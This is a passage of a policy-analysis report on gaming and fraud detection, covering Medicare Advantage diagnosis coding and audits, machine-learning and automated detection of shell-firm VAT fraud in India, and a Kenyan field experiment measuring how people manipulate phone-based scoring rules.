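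AI can make it cheaper to search patients' charts for extra diagnoses. MedPAC reports that some plans and vendors appear to use it to pick out the charts most likely to bring in revenue. The documents it cites are from 2020 and are better evidence that the practice exists than of how much it adds to payments. Any fall in the cost of a review makes more charts worth reading. For example, if an extra condition brings in $3,400 and a review costs $34, reviewing is profitable when more than one chart in 100 yields a new condition. If software cut the cost to $3.40, the threshold would fall to one in 1,000. Both review costs are hypothetical.

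Several lawsuits allege that insurers use chart reviews to add diagnosis codes but not to check the ones they have already submitted. Software used this way would raise payments even if every code it found were correct, because it would never remove wrong codes already submitted.

Doctors can use similar software to write up visits and suggest billing codes. An insurer pays more for a more complex visit, so it may program its own system to pay at a lower level than the doctor claimed, which is known as downcoding. The same company can therefore gain from software that adds diagnosis codes to its reports to Medicare and from software that lowers the billing codes on the bills it receives.

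### Intensive coding and fraudulent upcoding

Under Medicare's rules, a diagnosis counts if it comes from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a face-to-face visit with a health professional, and the medical record supports it. An insurer may report a real illness that it finds documented in a patient's chart, but it commits fraud if it knowingly reports an illness the patient does not have. Many cases are less clear, such as an old illness that a patient is no longer being treated for but mentions during a home visit.

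Writers define "upcoding" in different ways. Geruso and Layton apply it to any difference between a person's score in a private plan and the score the same person would have had in traditional Medicare, whether the cause is a useful check-up or a false diagnosis. Others use it only for illegal coding. It is clearer to call lawful coding that raises the score "intensive coding" and knowingly false coding "fraudulent upcoding". Both are gaming in the sense used here, since they raise measured illness without changing the patient's health. Intensive coding is unusual because it can make the proxy more accurate as a medical record but less accurate as a guide to payment.

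Recent enforcement gives some idea of what coding the government considers improper. *The Villages’ Medicare Advantage Saga Now Has a $541 Million Bill* (Rettino, 2026) reports that the company formerly behind The Villages Health, a medical group serving retirees in Florida, agreed to a $541.5 million settlement over allegations that it knowingly submitted false codes from 2020 to 2024. *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations* (Parduhn, 2026) describes a smaller case involving a primary care company and three years of codes. Federal auditors also found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026). A settlement resolves allegations without a trial, and an audit can show that a record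 doesn't support a code without showing that anyone lied.

It is hard to say how much of the extra coding is false. MedPAC cites one study in which insurers' data listed obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare's, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often. Another study, which used laboratory results and medical records, found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common among private plan members, although diabetes was. The extra codes may be false, or doctors in traditional Medicare may leave out real cases. Either way, the difference in health between the two groups seems smaller than the codes suggest.

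### Comparing the same patients under two systems

An insurer with high risk scores may be coding intensively, or it may simply have sick members. Geruso and Layton got around this problem by looking at whole counties. Suppose the people in a county would average 1.00 if they were all in traditional Medicare. If half of them join private plans that code in the same way, the county's average stays at 1.00, no matter whether the healthy or the sick half moves. If the private plans add 6.4% to each score, the average rises to 1.032. In the simplest version of their model,

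county average = *a* + *ρθ*

where *a* is what the average would be under traditional Medicare, *θ* is the share of people in private plans and *ρ* is the effect of private coding. The slope of the line is therefore the coding difference they wanted to measure.

The data covered 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011, when enrolment in private plans was growing quickly but at very different rates across counties. A rise of 10 percentage points in the private share was followed by a rise of 0.64 percentage points in the county's average risk score. This implies that a person's score was 6.4% higher in a private plan than it would have been in traditional Medicare, and the difference seemed to grow to 8.7% by the second year. In plans owned by doctors or hospitals, which have more control over what goes into the record, the difference was 16%. For real illness to produce a 6.4% rise, 39% of people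 in the market would have had to develop diabetes.

The method would fail if people's health worsened in the same places where private enrolment grew fastest. The timing of the effect makes this unlikely. Someone who switches to a private plan in January keeps a score based on the previous year's diagnoses, so private coding can't affect the score until the following year. Geruso and Layton found almost no effect in the year of the switch and a clear one afterwards. They also followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and joined Medicare, and found an effect of similar size. Neither test separates true codes from false ones. Geruso and Layton estimated that the extra coding would cost about $10.2 billion a year without any correction.

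In 2010, CMS began to correct for private plans recording more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does, by cutting all the plans' risk scores by the same percentage. The cut is now 5.9%, the legal minimum, which CMS has never exceeded since Congress set one. A uniform cut recovers money but hardly changes the incentive to record more diagnoses, because a diagnosis that was worth $3,400 is still worth about $3,200.

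### The $76 billion estimate

MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on private plan members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare, a difference of 14%. Coding accounts for $22 billion of this. A much larger part, $57 billion, comes from what MedPAC calls favourable selection. (The two add up to slightly more than $76 billion because payments would otherwise have been about $3 billion below traditional spending.)

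Favourable selection means that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before any insurer has changed their diagnosis codes. Two people with the same illnesses get the same score, but the one who goes to the doctor much less often may be more willing to accept a private plan's restrictions. MedPAC estimates that in 2023 members would have cost traditional Medicare about 9% less than the formula predicted. This can happen without anyone falsifying or even adding a diagnosis, so most of the $76 billion is not evidence of gaming by insurers.

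To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC compares the average scores of people in private plans and traditional Medicare who have the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status (whether they live in a nursing home, for example). It assumes that these groups are equally ill on average and attributes any difference in their scores to coding. The table shows the results, with projections for the last two years.

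| Payment year | Scores above traditional Medicare | After CMS's cut | Extra payments due to coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17% | 10% | $38 billion |
| 2024 | 14% | 8% | $33 billion |
| 2025 | 12% | 6% | $28 billion |
| 2026 | 10% | 4% | $22 billion |

Insurers vary widely around these averages. Among the ten largest in 2024, coding ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. About half of all insurers, covering 16% of members, coded so little that the uniform cut took away more than their coding had added. Like the eligible people who faced a raised cutoff, these insurers lose out because of what others do. MedPAC recommends using two years of diagnoses, excluding those found only in health risk assessments, and then adjusting for any remaining difference, possibly with larger cuts for groups of insurers that code more.

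### V28, a formula with less to gain from coding

The falling figures in the table are largely due to V28, a revised formula that CMS phased in over 2024, 2025 and 2026. It removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that CMS considered especially easy to add for payment. One condition it dropped was angina, a type of chest pain, which the most intensive fifth of contracts had been reporting 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. V28 also gives the same weight to diabetes with and without complications. Insurers had been reporting complications far more often than traditional Medicare did, and now they gain nothing by moving a patient from one diabetes category to another. But they also no longer get more for patients who really do have complications.

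MedPAC calculated 2024 scores under both formulas. Coding would have been 18% above traditional Medicare under the old formula and 9% above it under V28. Insurers that had coded most intensively generally had the largest drops. The average drop was 11.5 percentage points for insurers that were 20% to 25% above traditional Medicare under the old formula, and 1.6 points for those up to 10% below traditional Medicare. But insurers that started at similar levels dropped by different amounts. Three that were between 14.5% and 14.9% under the old formula were at 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% under V28, presumably because they had relied on different diagnoses.

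MedPAC had expected insurers to learn the new V28 list quickly, because coding grew faster after an earlier revision in 2014. Instead, V28 reduced coding by more than MedPAC had predicted. However, the 2024 scores used diagnoses from 2023, before V28 determined any payments, so they show how the new formula affects scores under old coding practices and very little about how insurers will adapt to it.

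Insurers' financial response is easier to see. They changed their bids, and average rebates reached a record $222 per member per month in 2026 despite V28. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that works on health policy, cites evidence that insurers absorbed over three-quarters of the lost revenue and left benefits, premiums and cost sharing largely unchanged.

For 2027, CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which the insurer has not tied to a particular visit (Georgetown CHIR, *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*). These reviews raised average scores by about 1.8% in 2021, according to research cited by Brookings (2026). The obvious response for insurers would be to find the visit and link the diagnosis to it. Brookings suggests that CMS's savings estimate assumes insurers would recover only a small fraction of the lost diagnoses this way. The final 2027 notice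 did change how certain diagnoses count (KFF, *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*), so later data should show how much insurers recover.

### Why CMS officials got a lower figure

In January 2026, CMS officials Albanese and colleagues published a much lower estimate of the effect of coding. They applied V28 to 2022 data and found that private plans' scores would be 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points too high after the cut required by law. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, point out that this calculation assumes insurers would not have changed their behaviour in response to V28, so they think it probably overstates how much V28 will achieve.

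The insurers' lobby made the disagreement look larger than it is. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) compared the officials' figure of 1.5–2% with the "10% previously estimated by MedPAC". MedPAC's new report, published the same day as the memo, gives a figure of 4% after the cut.

Much of the remaining gap seems to come from the two estimates describing different years. In both, V28 roughly halves the coding difference. If V28 had been fully in force in 2024, MedPAC's 9% would have left about 2.6% after the cut, not far from the officials' result for 2022. MedPAC assumes that coding grows by 0.7 percentage points a year, and two years of growth bring it to about 10% before the cut and 4% after it. That growth rate is based on a single year's change under the old formula, so it could easily be too high or too low. The projection also doesn't explicitly include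 a response to V28.

Another dispute is whether private plan members are as ill as similar people in traditional Medicare. If they are sicker in ways that age, sex and the other characteristics don't capture, MedPAC will count some of their illness as a coding effect. However, most studies using other methods have found somewhat larger coding effects than MedPAC has. One study of people who switched from traditional Medicare put the difference at 18.6% in 2021.

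The estimate of favourable selection matters more for the total and is probably harder to settle. MedPAC measures it among people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan, then applies the result to members who were never in traditional Medicare long enough to be measured. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* reaches a different figure and argues that differences between these groups can substantially change the estimate. MedPAC now adjusts for more of these differences, and it cites two studies that found even stronger selection among people who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible. The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the analysis at an insurers' event (Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

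### What an audit can catch

CMS also audits insurers by checking whether medical records support the diagnoses they reported. For payment years up to 2017, it audited roughly 5% of contracts a year, sampled 201 members from each, and could recover money only for those members. (A contract is the agreement under which an insurer offers one or more plans.) In a contract with 50,000 members sampled evenly, a false diagnosis would have had about a one in 5,000 chance of being checked in a given year. Audits of 37 contracts for 2007 recovered $13.7 million. Insurers may have worried about lawsuits, but the audits themselves added little to the manipulation cost.

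In 2023, CMS adopted a rule that would let it apply the error rate in a sample to many more of a contract's members, starting with payments for 2018. A federal court struck the rule down in September 2025 on procedural grounds, and CMS has filed a notice of appeal. The agency had announced in May 2025 that it would audit every contract, using more staff and better technology. It also uses a model to choose which members' diagnosis codes to audit, selecting those whose payment scores are likely to fall most as a result.

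Even a perfect audit would leave much of the problem in place, because it checks only whether the record supports a diagnosis. A true diagnosis that an insurer found by searching old charts passes the audit and still raises the payment, even if a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have recorded it. Changing the payment formula can reduce the reward for adding such diagnoses, while audits are better suited to catching false codes.

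### Ranking insurers by willingness to game

If auditors can't check everyone thoroughly, they need to know where to start. The obvious choice is the insurer that reports the most illness, but it may simply have the sickest members. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, extend the strategic classification model to deal with this. Each insurer has members of whom a share *d*\* truly have some condition, and it chooses a share *d* to report. In the simplest case, it picks the *d* that maximises

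*d* − *λ*(*d* − *d*\*)²

so each extra diagnosis brings the same reward, while the cost of exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration. The number *λ* measures how reluctant the insurer is to game. Setting the derivative to zero gives *d* = *d*\* + 1/(2*λ*), which means that an insurer with a low *λ* exaggerates more.

The government sees *d* but not *d*\*, so it can't calculate *λ*, only a minimum for it. In the worst case, every reported diagnosis is false, *d*\* is zero and *λ* equals 1/(2*d*). If some diagnoses are true, *λ* is higher, and if all are true, it has no upper limit. Chang and colleagues use two insurers to show why ranking by this minimum is a bad idea.

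| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members who have the condition (*d*\*) | 5% | 12% |
| Reluctance to game (*λ*) | 10 | 30 |
| Members reported to have it (*d*) | 10% | 13.7% |
| Minimum *λ* calculated from the report | 5 | 3.66 |

Insurer 1 reports twice its true rate, while Insurer 2 adds less than two percentage points to its own. But Insurer 2 has the lower minimum because its members are sicker, so an auditor who relied on the minimum would investigate the wrong company.

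Insurers can be ranked by comparing what each would have reported for the same patients. For Insurer 1's members, Insurer 2 would have reported 6.7% rather than the 10% that Insurer 1 reported. For Insurer 2's members, Insurer 1 would have reported 17% rather than the 13.7% that Insurer 2 reported. Insurer 1 reports more in both comparisons, which gives the right order even though neither *λ* is known. Nobody can actually swap the members, so Chang and colleagues estimate the result by comparing patients with similar recorded characteristics, much as a medical researcher might compare two treatments without a randomised trial. They prove that the ranking is correct if the data include everything that affects both a patient's choice of insurer and their true illness, if every kind of patient could have joined any of the insurers, and if gaming explains all the remaining differences. The last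 condition is hard to meet, because an insurer whose doctors are better at finding real disease would also appear to be gaming.

Many fraud detectors instead search for unusual records, but gamed data can look normal. If most insurers exaggerate, exaggerated figures are typical. In the example, the more honest insurer has the more extreme figure. A small increase spread over many patients may also leave each record looking ordinary, because a record with a false diabetes code looks much like the record of a patient who has diabetes. The 45,000 identical scores in one Colombian municipality were easy to spot because whoever produced them had not tried to vary them.

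Chang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 20 insurers. When insurers' patients differed a lot and auditors could check seven insurers, the best version of their method found 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for a standard detector of unusual records. Ranking by reported illness alone could do worse than choosing at random. When the insurers' patients were alike, the standard detector did about as well as the new method. The artificial insurers behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the test probably overstates how well the method works. They also tried the method on real claims, but this test was less informative. Data on private plans were hard to get, so they compared US states in traditional Medicare. States with more for-profit providers tended to rank higher, but the strongest of these correlations was only 0.29, and they were the highest among 104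 statistics, some of which would look related by chance.

Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, later applied the idea to private plans. They studied 128,455 people who had moved from traditional Medicare to one of 427 contracts in 2019, so that everyone's earlier diagnoses came from the same system. They compared contracts within local markets, adjusting for patients' previous risk scores, and combined the comparisons into a national ranking, as a chess rating combines the results of many games. Patients with a given diagnosis were somewhat less likely to receive a relevant treatment in higher-ranked contracts. The difference between adjacent tenths of the ranking ranged from 0.13 percentage points for diabetes with complications to 1.08 for chronic obstructive lung disease. False or trivial diagnoses would produce this pattern, but so would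 a plan that restricts treatment.

In a simulation where misreporting was fairly rare and varied widely between contracts, auditing the top tenth of contracts in a moderately inaccurate ranking caught 83.6% of the misreporting, while random audits caught 10%. When misreporting was common and similar across contracts, the same approach caught less than 20%. The ranking is also purely relative, so if every insurer in a market bought the same software and added the same number of diagnoses, their positions would not change.

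## Shell companies and an accurate tax fraud model in India

Researchers in India tested a fraud score on real inspections, whereas the evidence for auditing the highest-ranked Medicare Advantage insurers first came from simulations. They used the score to identify suspicious firms, had tax inspectors visit some of them, and withheld others at random to measure the effect of the visits. The score came from a machine-learning model trained to detect fraud, while the scores in Colombia and Medicare Advantage came from fixed formulas with other purposes. The claimants are firms that report purchases to lower their tax bills, with help from firms that exist only on paper.

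### How a firm that doesn't exist lowers a real firm's tax

Under a value added tax (VAT), each firm owes tax on its sales minus its purchases. *Who is Bogus* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2018) illustrates this with three firms. Firm A sells copper to Firm C for $60. Firm C makes circuits and sells them for $80 to Firm D, which sells smartphones to the public for $90. A owes tax on $60, C on $20 and D on $10, so at a rate of 10% the government collects $9 on a total of $90.

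The deduction for tax already paid on purchases is called an input tax credit. It gives buyers and sellers opposing interests. C wants the copper purchase recorded so it can claim the credit, while A would rather hide the sale. A tax office can compare their returns and look for a mismatch.

A bogus firm, B, can file returns that match A's even though the two never traded. B gives A an invoice for $41 of goods that never existed, and A now owes tax on only $19. B has to account for $41 of sales, so it needs purchases too. D can provide them because it sells phones to members of the public, who file no returns that could contradict its own. D reports $40 of these sales as sales to B, which leaves D's own tax unchanged.

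| Firm | Taxed amount without B | Taxed amount with B |
|---|---|---|
| A (copper) | $60 | $19 |
| B (bogus) | – | $1 |
| C (circuits) | $20 | $20 |
| D (smartphones) | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $90 | $50 |

The government collects $5 instead of $9, and the participants share the other $4. Media reports put the loss from such schemes in Delhi at about $300 million a year, though Mahajan and colleagues say nobody knows the exact amount.

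### Learning from the firms that inspectors had caught

Delhi's tax officials already chose which firms to inspect by looking for little tax relative to turnover, high turnover, many revised returns or an invalid address. They cancelled the registration of any firm that failed the inspection. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) reports that the department kept no organised record of which firms it had inspected, when or why. It recorded the firms whose registration it cancelled but not the ones that turned out to be genuine.

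The team therefore had a few hundred firms labelled "bogus" and more than 300,000 whose status was unknown. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to tell the labelled firms from all the rest. They scored each unknown firm with a version of the model that had not seen it in training. The model scored each period's return separately, and the team combined the results into one score per firm. It also used information about trading partners, because bogus firms tended to have low profit margins and to trade with other low-margin firms.

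The table shows how many known bogus firms appeared at each level of the ranking.

| Rank by score | Firms | Known bogus firms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | 400 | 305 | 76% |
| 401–800 | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| 801–1,200 | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| 1,201–2,500 | 1,300 | 29 | 2% |
| All others | 313,229 | 132 | 0.04% |

More than half of the known bogus firms were in the top 400. Some of the other 95 firms may have been bogus but never caught, so the true share could be higher than 76%. But the test used only past cancellations, so it can't measure how well the model finds bogus firms unlike the ones the department already knew how to catch.

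A stricter test simulated using the model at six past dates. For each date, the team discarded everything the department learned afterwards and calculated what share of the 400 highest-scoring firms the department later cancelled. The share was 39% at three of the dates and 24% at the earliest. It fell to 11% and 2% at the last two, but the data contained few cancellations after those dates. *Who's bogus* (2018) estimates that the model could have recovered $40 million in revenue. This depends on the losses stopping when a bogus firm closes, and Mahajan and colleagues' 2019 slides list displacement, where the fraud moves elsewhere, as an open question.

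### Accurate inspections with no significant gain

For the field test in *Is Model Accuracy Enough*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state, which *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, 2026) identifies as Delhi. Inspectors then visited firms that the model had marked as suspicious. The model proved accurate both in simulation and in these visits. The International Growth Centre's *How can AI help detect non-compliance and improve tax enforcement* reports that the share of firms checked by auditors that turned out to be non-compliant rose by 15 percentage points.

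Barwahwala and colleagues had also withheld a randomly selected group of firms from inspection. Since only chance separated these firms from the inspected ones, a clear difference in outcomes would show the effect of the inspections. The researchers compared how many fraudulent registrations the department cancelled and how much tax it recovered, and found no significant increase in either. The inspections may still have increased enforcement, but by an amount too small or too uncertain for the study to detect.

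Inspectors could find more bogus firms without the department closing more of them. Suppose the model flags 200 firms, of which 150 don't exist. Inspectors visit 100 and find 75 that don't exist, and the 100 withheld from inspection contain about 75 as well. If the department cancels 40 registrations in the inspected group and 38 in the withheld group through routine work, the inspections have added only two cancellations. They would also add two if paperwork stalled almost everywhere and the department cancelled three registrations in the inspected group and one in the other. The hit rate is 75% in both cases.

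Barwahwala and colleagues give two explanations, selection bias and institutional friction in fitting the model into existing administrative systems. The case with 40 and 38 cancellations shows one way selection bias could matter, since a model trained on firms the department has caught may be best at finding firms the department would catch anyway. The case with three and one cancellations illustrates institutional friction.

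The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* adds that the model was trained on proxies that only partly matched violations the department could legally act on. For instance, an inspector who finds an empty office may still lack proof that a particular invoice is false. Mittra and colleagues put more weight on friction and a lack of resources in the audit teams.

The random comparison supports the finding much better than it supports any of these explanations. Barwahwala and colleagues base their explanations on a close analysis of the department's procedures. That analysis can show where cases stalled, but it is weaker evidence of how many more cancellations a smoother process would have produced.

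Friction also appeared in Senegal, where, according to the International Growth Centre, officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit if an algorithm had chosen it than if an inspector had. The audits that inspectors chose also uncovered more evasion, so the officials' reluctance may have been partly justified.

Tax is also hard to recover from a shell company, which may own nothing worth seizing. The tax savings go to its clients, and Mahajan and colleagues warned in 2018 that getting money back from trading partners would not be easy. Ecuador's tax authority pursued the clients of such firms, and they made $20.6 million in back payments within three months. What a tax office does after correctly identifying a shell company may therefore matter as much as the identification.

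### Are closed firms replaced by new ones?

Mahajan and colleagues predicted in 2018 that better targeting would lead fraudsters to create more bogus firms, and to do so faster. The prediction is plausible, but it isn't evidence that this happened. Mittra and colleagues write that such firms can easily close and reopen under another identity, but give no figures for how often this happens. The two enforcement measures in the field test wouldn't show how often either, since a cancelled registration counts as a success even if the same people register a new firm a week later.

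The 2019 slides propose a way to find out. If inspections are random, some clients will lose more of their bogus suppliers than others by chance. Researchers could then see whether those clients pay more tax or buy invoices from someone else.

There is better evidence that bogus firms had adapted to the department's older rules. In the Delhi data, they were most common among firms with a middling ratio of tax paid to turnover. One interpretation, given in the 2018 slides, is that bogus firms knew officials watched the extremes and avoided them. This motive is an inference, because a firm that imitates an ordinary business would also end up in the middle. But the concentration in the middle is more striking because officials had been looking for low ratios, which should have made low ratios especially common among the firms they caught.

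Fraudsters elsewhere in India also hide their activity. *Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading* (2022), a study for the tax department of Telangana state, describes dealers who set up shell companies and pass fictitious sales among them to escape detection. The Central Board of Indirect Taxes & Customs' *Guidelines for Special All-India Drive against fake registrations* (2023) cover people who register bogus firms under someone else's identity. India's Ministry of Finance later reported that a national drive had detected 29,273 bogus firms, with suspected evasion of about 440 billion rupees. Stolen identities would make it easier to replace a closed firm, but none of these sources tracks the same people from one firm to the next.

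### Blocking the credit instead of chasing the firm

In 2017 India replaced most of its state VATs with a national goods and services tax (GST), which works in much the same way. Sellers file two returns. One lists their invoices and generates credits for their customers, and the other reports total sales and requires a payment. Some sellers filed the first without the second, so their customers received credits for tax that nobody had paid.

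From August 2021, the online system blocked a firm from filing the credit return if it had not filed its payment returns for the previous two months. This simple automatic rule used no AI and needed neither an inspector nor a higher penalty. Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Revenue Collection Capacity through Automation*, studied the rule's effects in Delhi.

They began by identifying probable sources of fake credits from returns filed between January and June 2021. Most had reported at least 10% more sales in their credit returns than in their payment returns, and a smaller group had issued large credits while paying nothing. Together these firms made up 0.3% of taxpayers but accounted for 60% of the excess credits. The researchers compared them, before and after the change, with other firms of similar age, size, type of business and filing history. Firms were not randomly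 assigned to the two groups, so the comparison depends on the assumption that both would have followed similar paths without the change.

After the change, the suspected firms became 2.9 percentage points less likely to file a credit return in a given month. About 5.5% had not been filing one before, so non-filing rose by roughly half. They were no more likely to start filing payment returns. The rule most directly affected suspected firms that had already skipped a payment return, and their filing of credit returns fell by 10.9 points. Most of those that stopped filing credit returns seem to have stopped filing altogether, since the share filing neither return rose by 9.7 points.

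Firms with unusually large discrepancies in one period might have smaller ones in the next even without a new rule. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by identifying suspect firms using only data from the first three months of 2021. Those firms' credit filing didn't fall significantly until the rule took effect.

The researchers also followed clients that had received at least 5% of their credits from suspected firms. These clients' net tax payments rose by about 5%, with no clear fall in sales, and eight months later they had not replaced the lost credits. The lack of replacement is the best evidence in the Indian studies against displacement, because the measure covers credits from every supplier, including any new shell company. If the lost purchases had been real, the clients would presumably have needed another supplier or had less to sell.

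But a seller of fake invoices could also look for new clients. If some of these clients were in the comparison group, their tax payments would fall, and the policy would look slightly more effective than it was. The rule also left a large gap because it did not compare the amounts declared on the two returns. Only 12% to 14% of the excess credits came from firms that had skipped the payment return. The rest came from firms that filed both returns but declared less on the one that required payment. Suspected firms did not start filing more payment returns, so there is little sign that blocked firms switched to this method.

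Gupta and colleagues estimate the gain at 1.6 to 5.4 billion rupees a year (about $22 million to $73 million), or roughly 1.5% to 4.5% of suspected credit fraud in Delhi. The higher figure includes firms that lost their registration during the study, so it may partly reflect other work by the tax office.

Automatic rules can also punish honest mistakes. Mittra and colleagues cite a study of Uganda in which buyers and sellers reported different amounts in 79% of the monthly records compared. In Delhi, the rule had almost no effect on firms with very small discrepancies, which is reassuring, but an honest firm that was short of cash for two months would also have been unable to issue credits.

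The GST rule produced a measurable gain even though it was far cruder than the fraud model. One likely reason is that the online system applied the block automatically, while a score on an inspector's list still needed a visit, a legal case and a recovery. But the two studies cover different measures and use different methods, so they can't show that blocking is always better. A block also works only if the suspicious behaviour shows in the returns. It would not catch Firm B in the smartphone example, which files all its returns and pays its small tax bill.

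### Why some inspections should be random

The Delhi model learned only from firms that inspectors had chosen to visit, a problem known as selective labels. The problem gets worse if the office then uses the model to choose the next visits. An office that inspects only firms with high scores gets new labels only for the kinds of firm it already suspects, and retraining can't teach the model about a scheme that no inspector has seen. In welfare, the same problem can keep investigators returning to groups they suspected in the past, a danger that also arises in the Dutch benefits cases.

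Suppose a tax office can visit 100 firms a year and is concerned about two groups of 1,000 firms each. Group A contains firms that pay little tax for their turnover, and 200 of them are bogus. Group B contains new firms with ordinary figures, and 20 of them are bogus. The office knows both rates, so it visits only firms in Group A and finds about 20 bogus firms a year.

Now the fraudsters move, leaving 60 bogus firms in A and 160 in B. The total is still 220, but the office finds only six a year. It retrains its model, which lowers the estimate for A from 20% to 6%. The estimate for B stays at 2% because nobody has visited B, so the office keeps searching A. It will go on finding six bogus firms a year when it could find 16 in B, and it may believe that fraud has fallen by 70%.

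Ten random visits a year to B would have reduced the office's detections by about two a year while the old pattern lasted. After the move, they would find an average of 1.6 bogus firms a year. The chance of finding none would be 17% in the first year and 3% over two years. The visits would also help the office tell evasion from deterrence, because if fraudsters had given up, the visits to B would still find very few bogus firms.

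Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study the same problem for insurers. In their model, the probability that a claim is fraudulent is

*g*(*θ*₁*x*₁ + *θ*₂*x*₂)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two features of the claim, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are weights the insurer wants to learn, and *g* turns the total into a probability. In their simulation both features lie between 0 and 1, and both true weights are 1. An insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claim picks one with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 every time. It can learn that the weights add up to 2, but not whether they are 1 and 1 or, say, 1.5 and 0.5. For a claim with only the first feature, those two pairs give fraud probabilities of 73% and 82%, and more investigations of the same kind will never settle which is right.

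Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. In 50 simulated runs of 1,000 investigations each, this method approached the true weights, while always choosing the claim with the highest predicted chance of fraud led to wrong ones. They prove that learning converges if an endless series of investigations would contain enough information to recover the weights. They conjecture that a more practical condition is also sufficient, which is roughly that the investigated claims keep varying enough to separate the effect of each feature. Formally, the average of the matrices *XX*′, where *X* is the list of features of an investigated claim, must converge to an invertible matrix. They have not proved that their random method always converges.

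In the tax example, their method would at first send about nine of the 100 visits to B. Once the estimate for A had dropped to 6%, it would send 25 there, and the office would soon discover the new scheme. When both estimates were correct, 73 visits would go to B and 27 to A. The office would then find about 13 bogus firms a year, three fewer than if it made every visit in B, because it would keep monitoring A.

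Random checks also burden honest firms. At the start of the example, 98% of the visits to B would be to honest firms. Mahajan and colleagues still planned to inspect firms at different levels of the model's score, because nobody knew what share of all firms was bogus.

The simulations by Revelas and colleagues assume that the true weights never change. Fraudsters who adapt can change them, so an office has to keep making some random checks even after its estimates seem to have settled. Retraining on the results still updates the model only after people have changed their behavior, which is why the field experiment in Kenya tested a rule designed to account for their response in advance.

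## A field experiment in Kenya with a rule that expects gaming

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) paid people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones, measured how much each reward changed their behavior, and built those measurements into a scoring rule before applying it to anyone.

The experiment ran in 2019 and early 2020 with 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. An app recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones, such as how many calls they made, and a formula turned some of these into a weekly payment. The design copies digital credit, in which a lender's app uses this kind of data to calculate how much to lend. A draft of the same paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time.

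Financial regulations prevented the team from making loans, so it paid people according to a prediction of their income, intelligence or some other trait. Machine learning produced the formulas, which were simple and not meant to detect fraud. Sending fewer texts to look like a high earner was gaming, but it was legal, and the app more or less encouraged it.

### Paying for calls and texts

Each week the app offered participants a new challenge. In control weeks they got the same money whatever they did. In other weeks their pay depended on one behaviour, at a rate of, for instance, 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. The team chose the behaviour and the rate at random, so differences in how people responded could be attributed to the rate. A few rates were negative, so participants lost money each time they engaged in the behaviour.

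People changed some behaviours far more than others. Björkegren and colleagues found that each extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent in a week by about 25, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The estimate for texts has a standard error of 16, so the ratio between the two is very rough. The broader pattern is still believable. Texts were easier to change than calls, and what people sent was easier to change than what they received.

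To turn these responses into manipulation costs, the team assumed that each person weighs the payment against the trouble of earning it. Let *x* be the list of things a person would do anyway and *z* the list of things they actually do. The rule pays a fixed amount α plus a weight for each behaviour, and β is the list of weights. The person chooses *z* to maximise

α + β′*z* − ½(*z* − *x*)′*C*(*z* − *x*)

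where β′*z* means multiplying each behaviour by its weight and adding up the results. *C* is a table of manipulation costs. The last term makes small changes cheap and large ones expensive. At the best choice, a little more of any behaviour brings in exactly as much as it costs, which means that β − *C*(*z* − *x*) = 0. Solving for *z* gives the response

*x*\* = *x* + *C*⁻¹β

With a single behaviour, this is *x* plus the weight divided by the cost, β/*c*, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. For outgoing calls, the estimated *c* was 0.48, so a rule that pays 0.625 cents per call should lead people to make about 1.3 extra calls a week. For outgoing texts, *c* was only 0.035, so a rule that deducts 0.395 cents per text should lead people to send about 11 fewer a week.

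*C* is a table rather than a list because changing one behaviour can make another easier or harder. Paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most of these cross-effects were too imprecise to use, so Björkegren and colleagues set them all to zero. When they checked their assumption about how costs grow, the results fit it reasonably well. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, although people seemed to respond less to deductions.

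Gaming ability also varied between people. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier than the rest, so most of the variation came from things the team couldn't observe.

### Why it matters that some people game more easily

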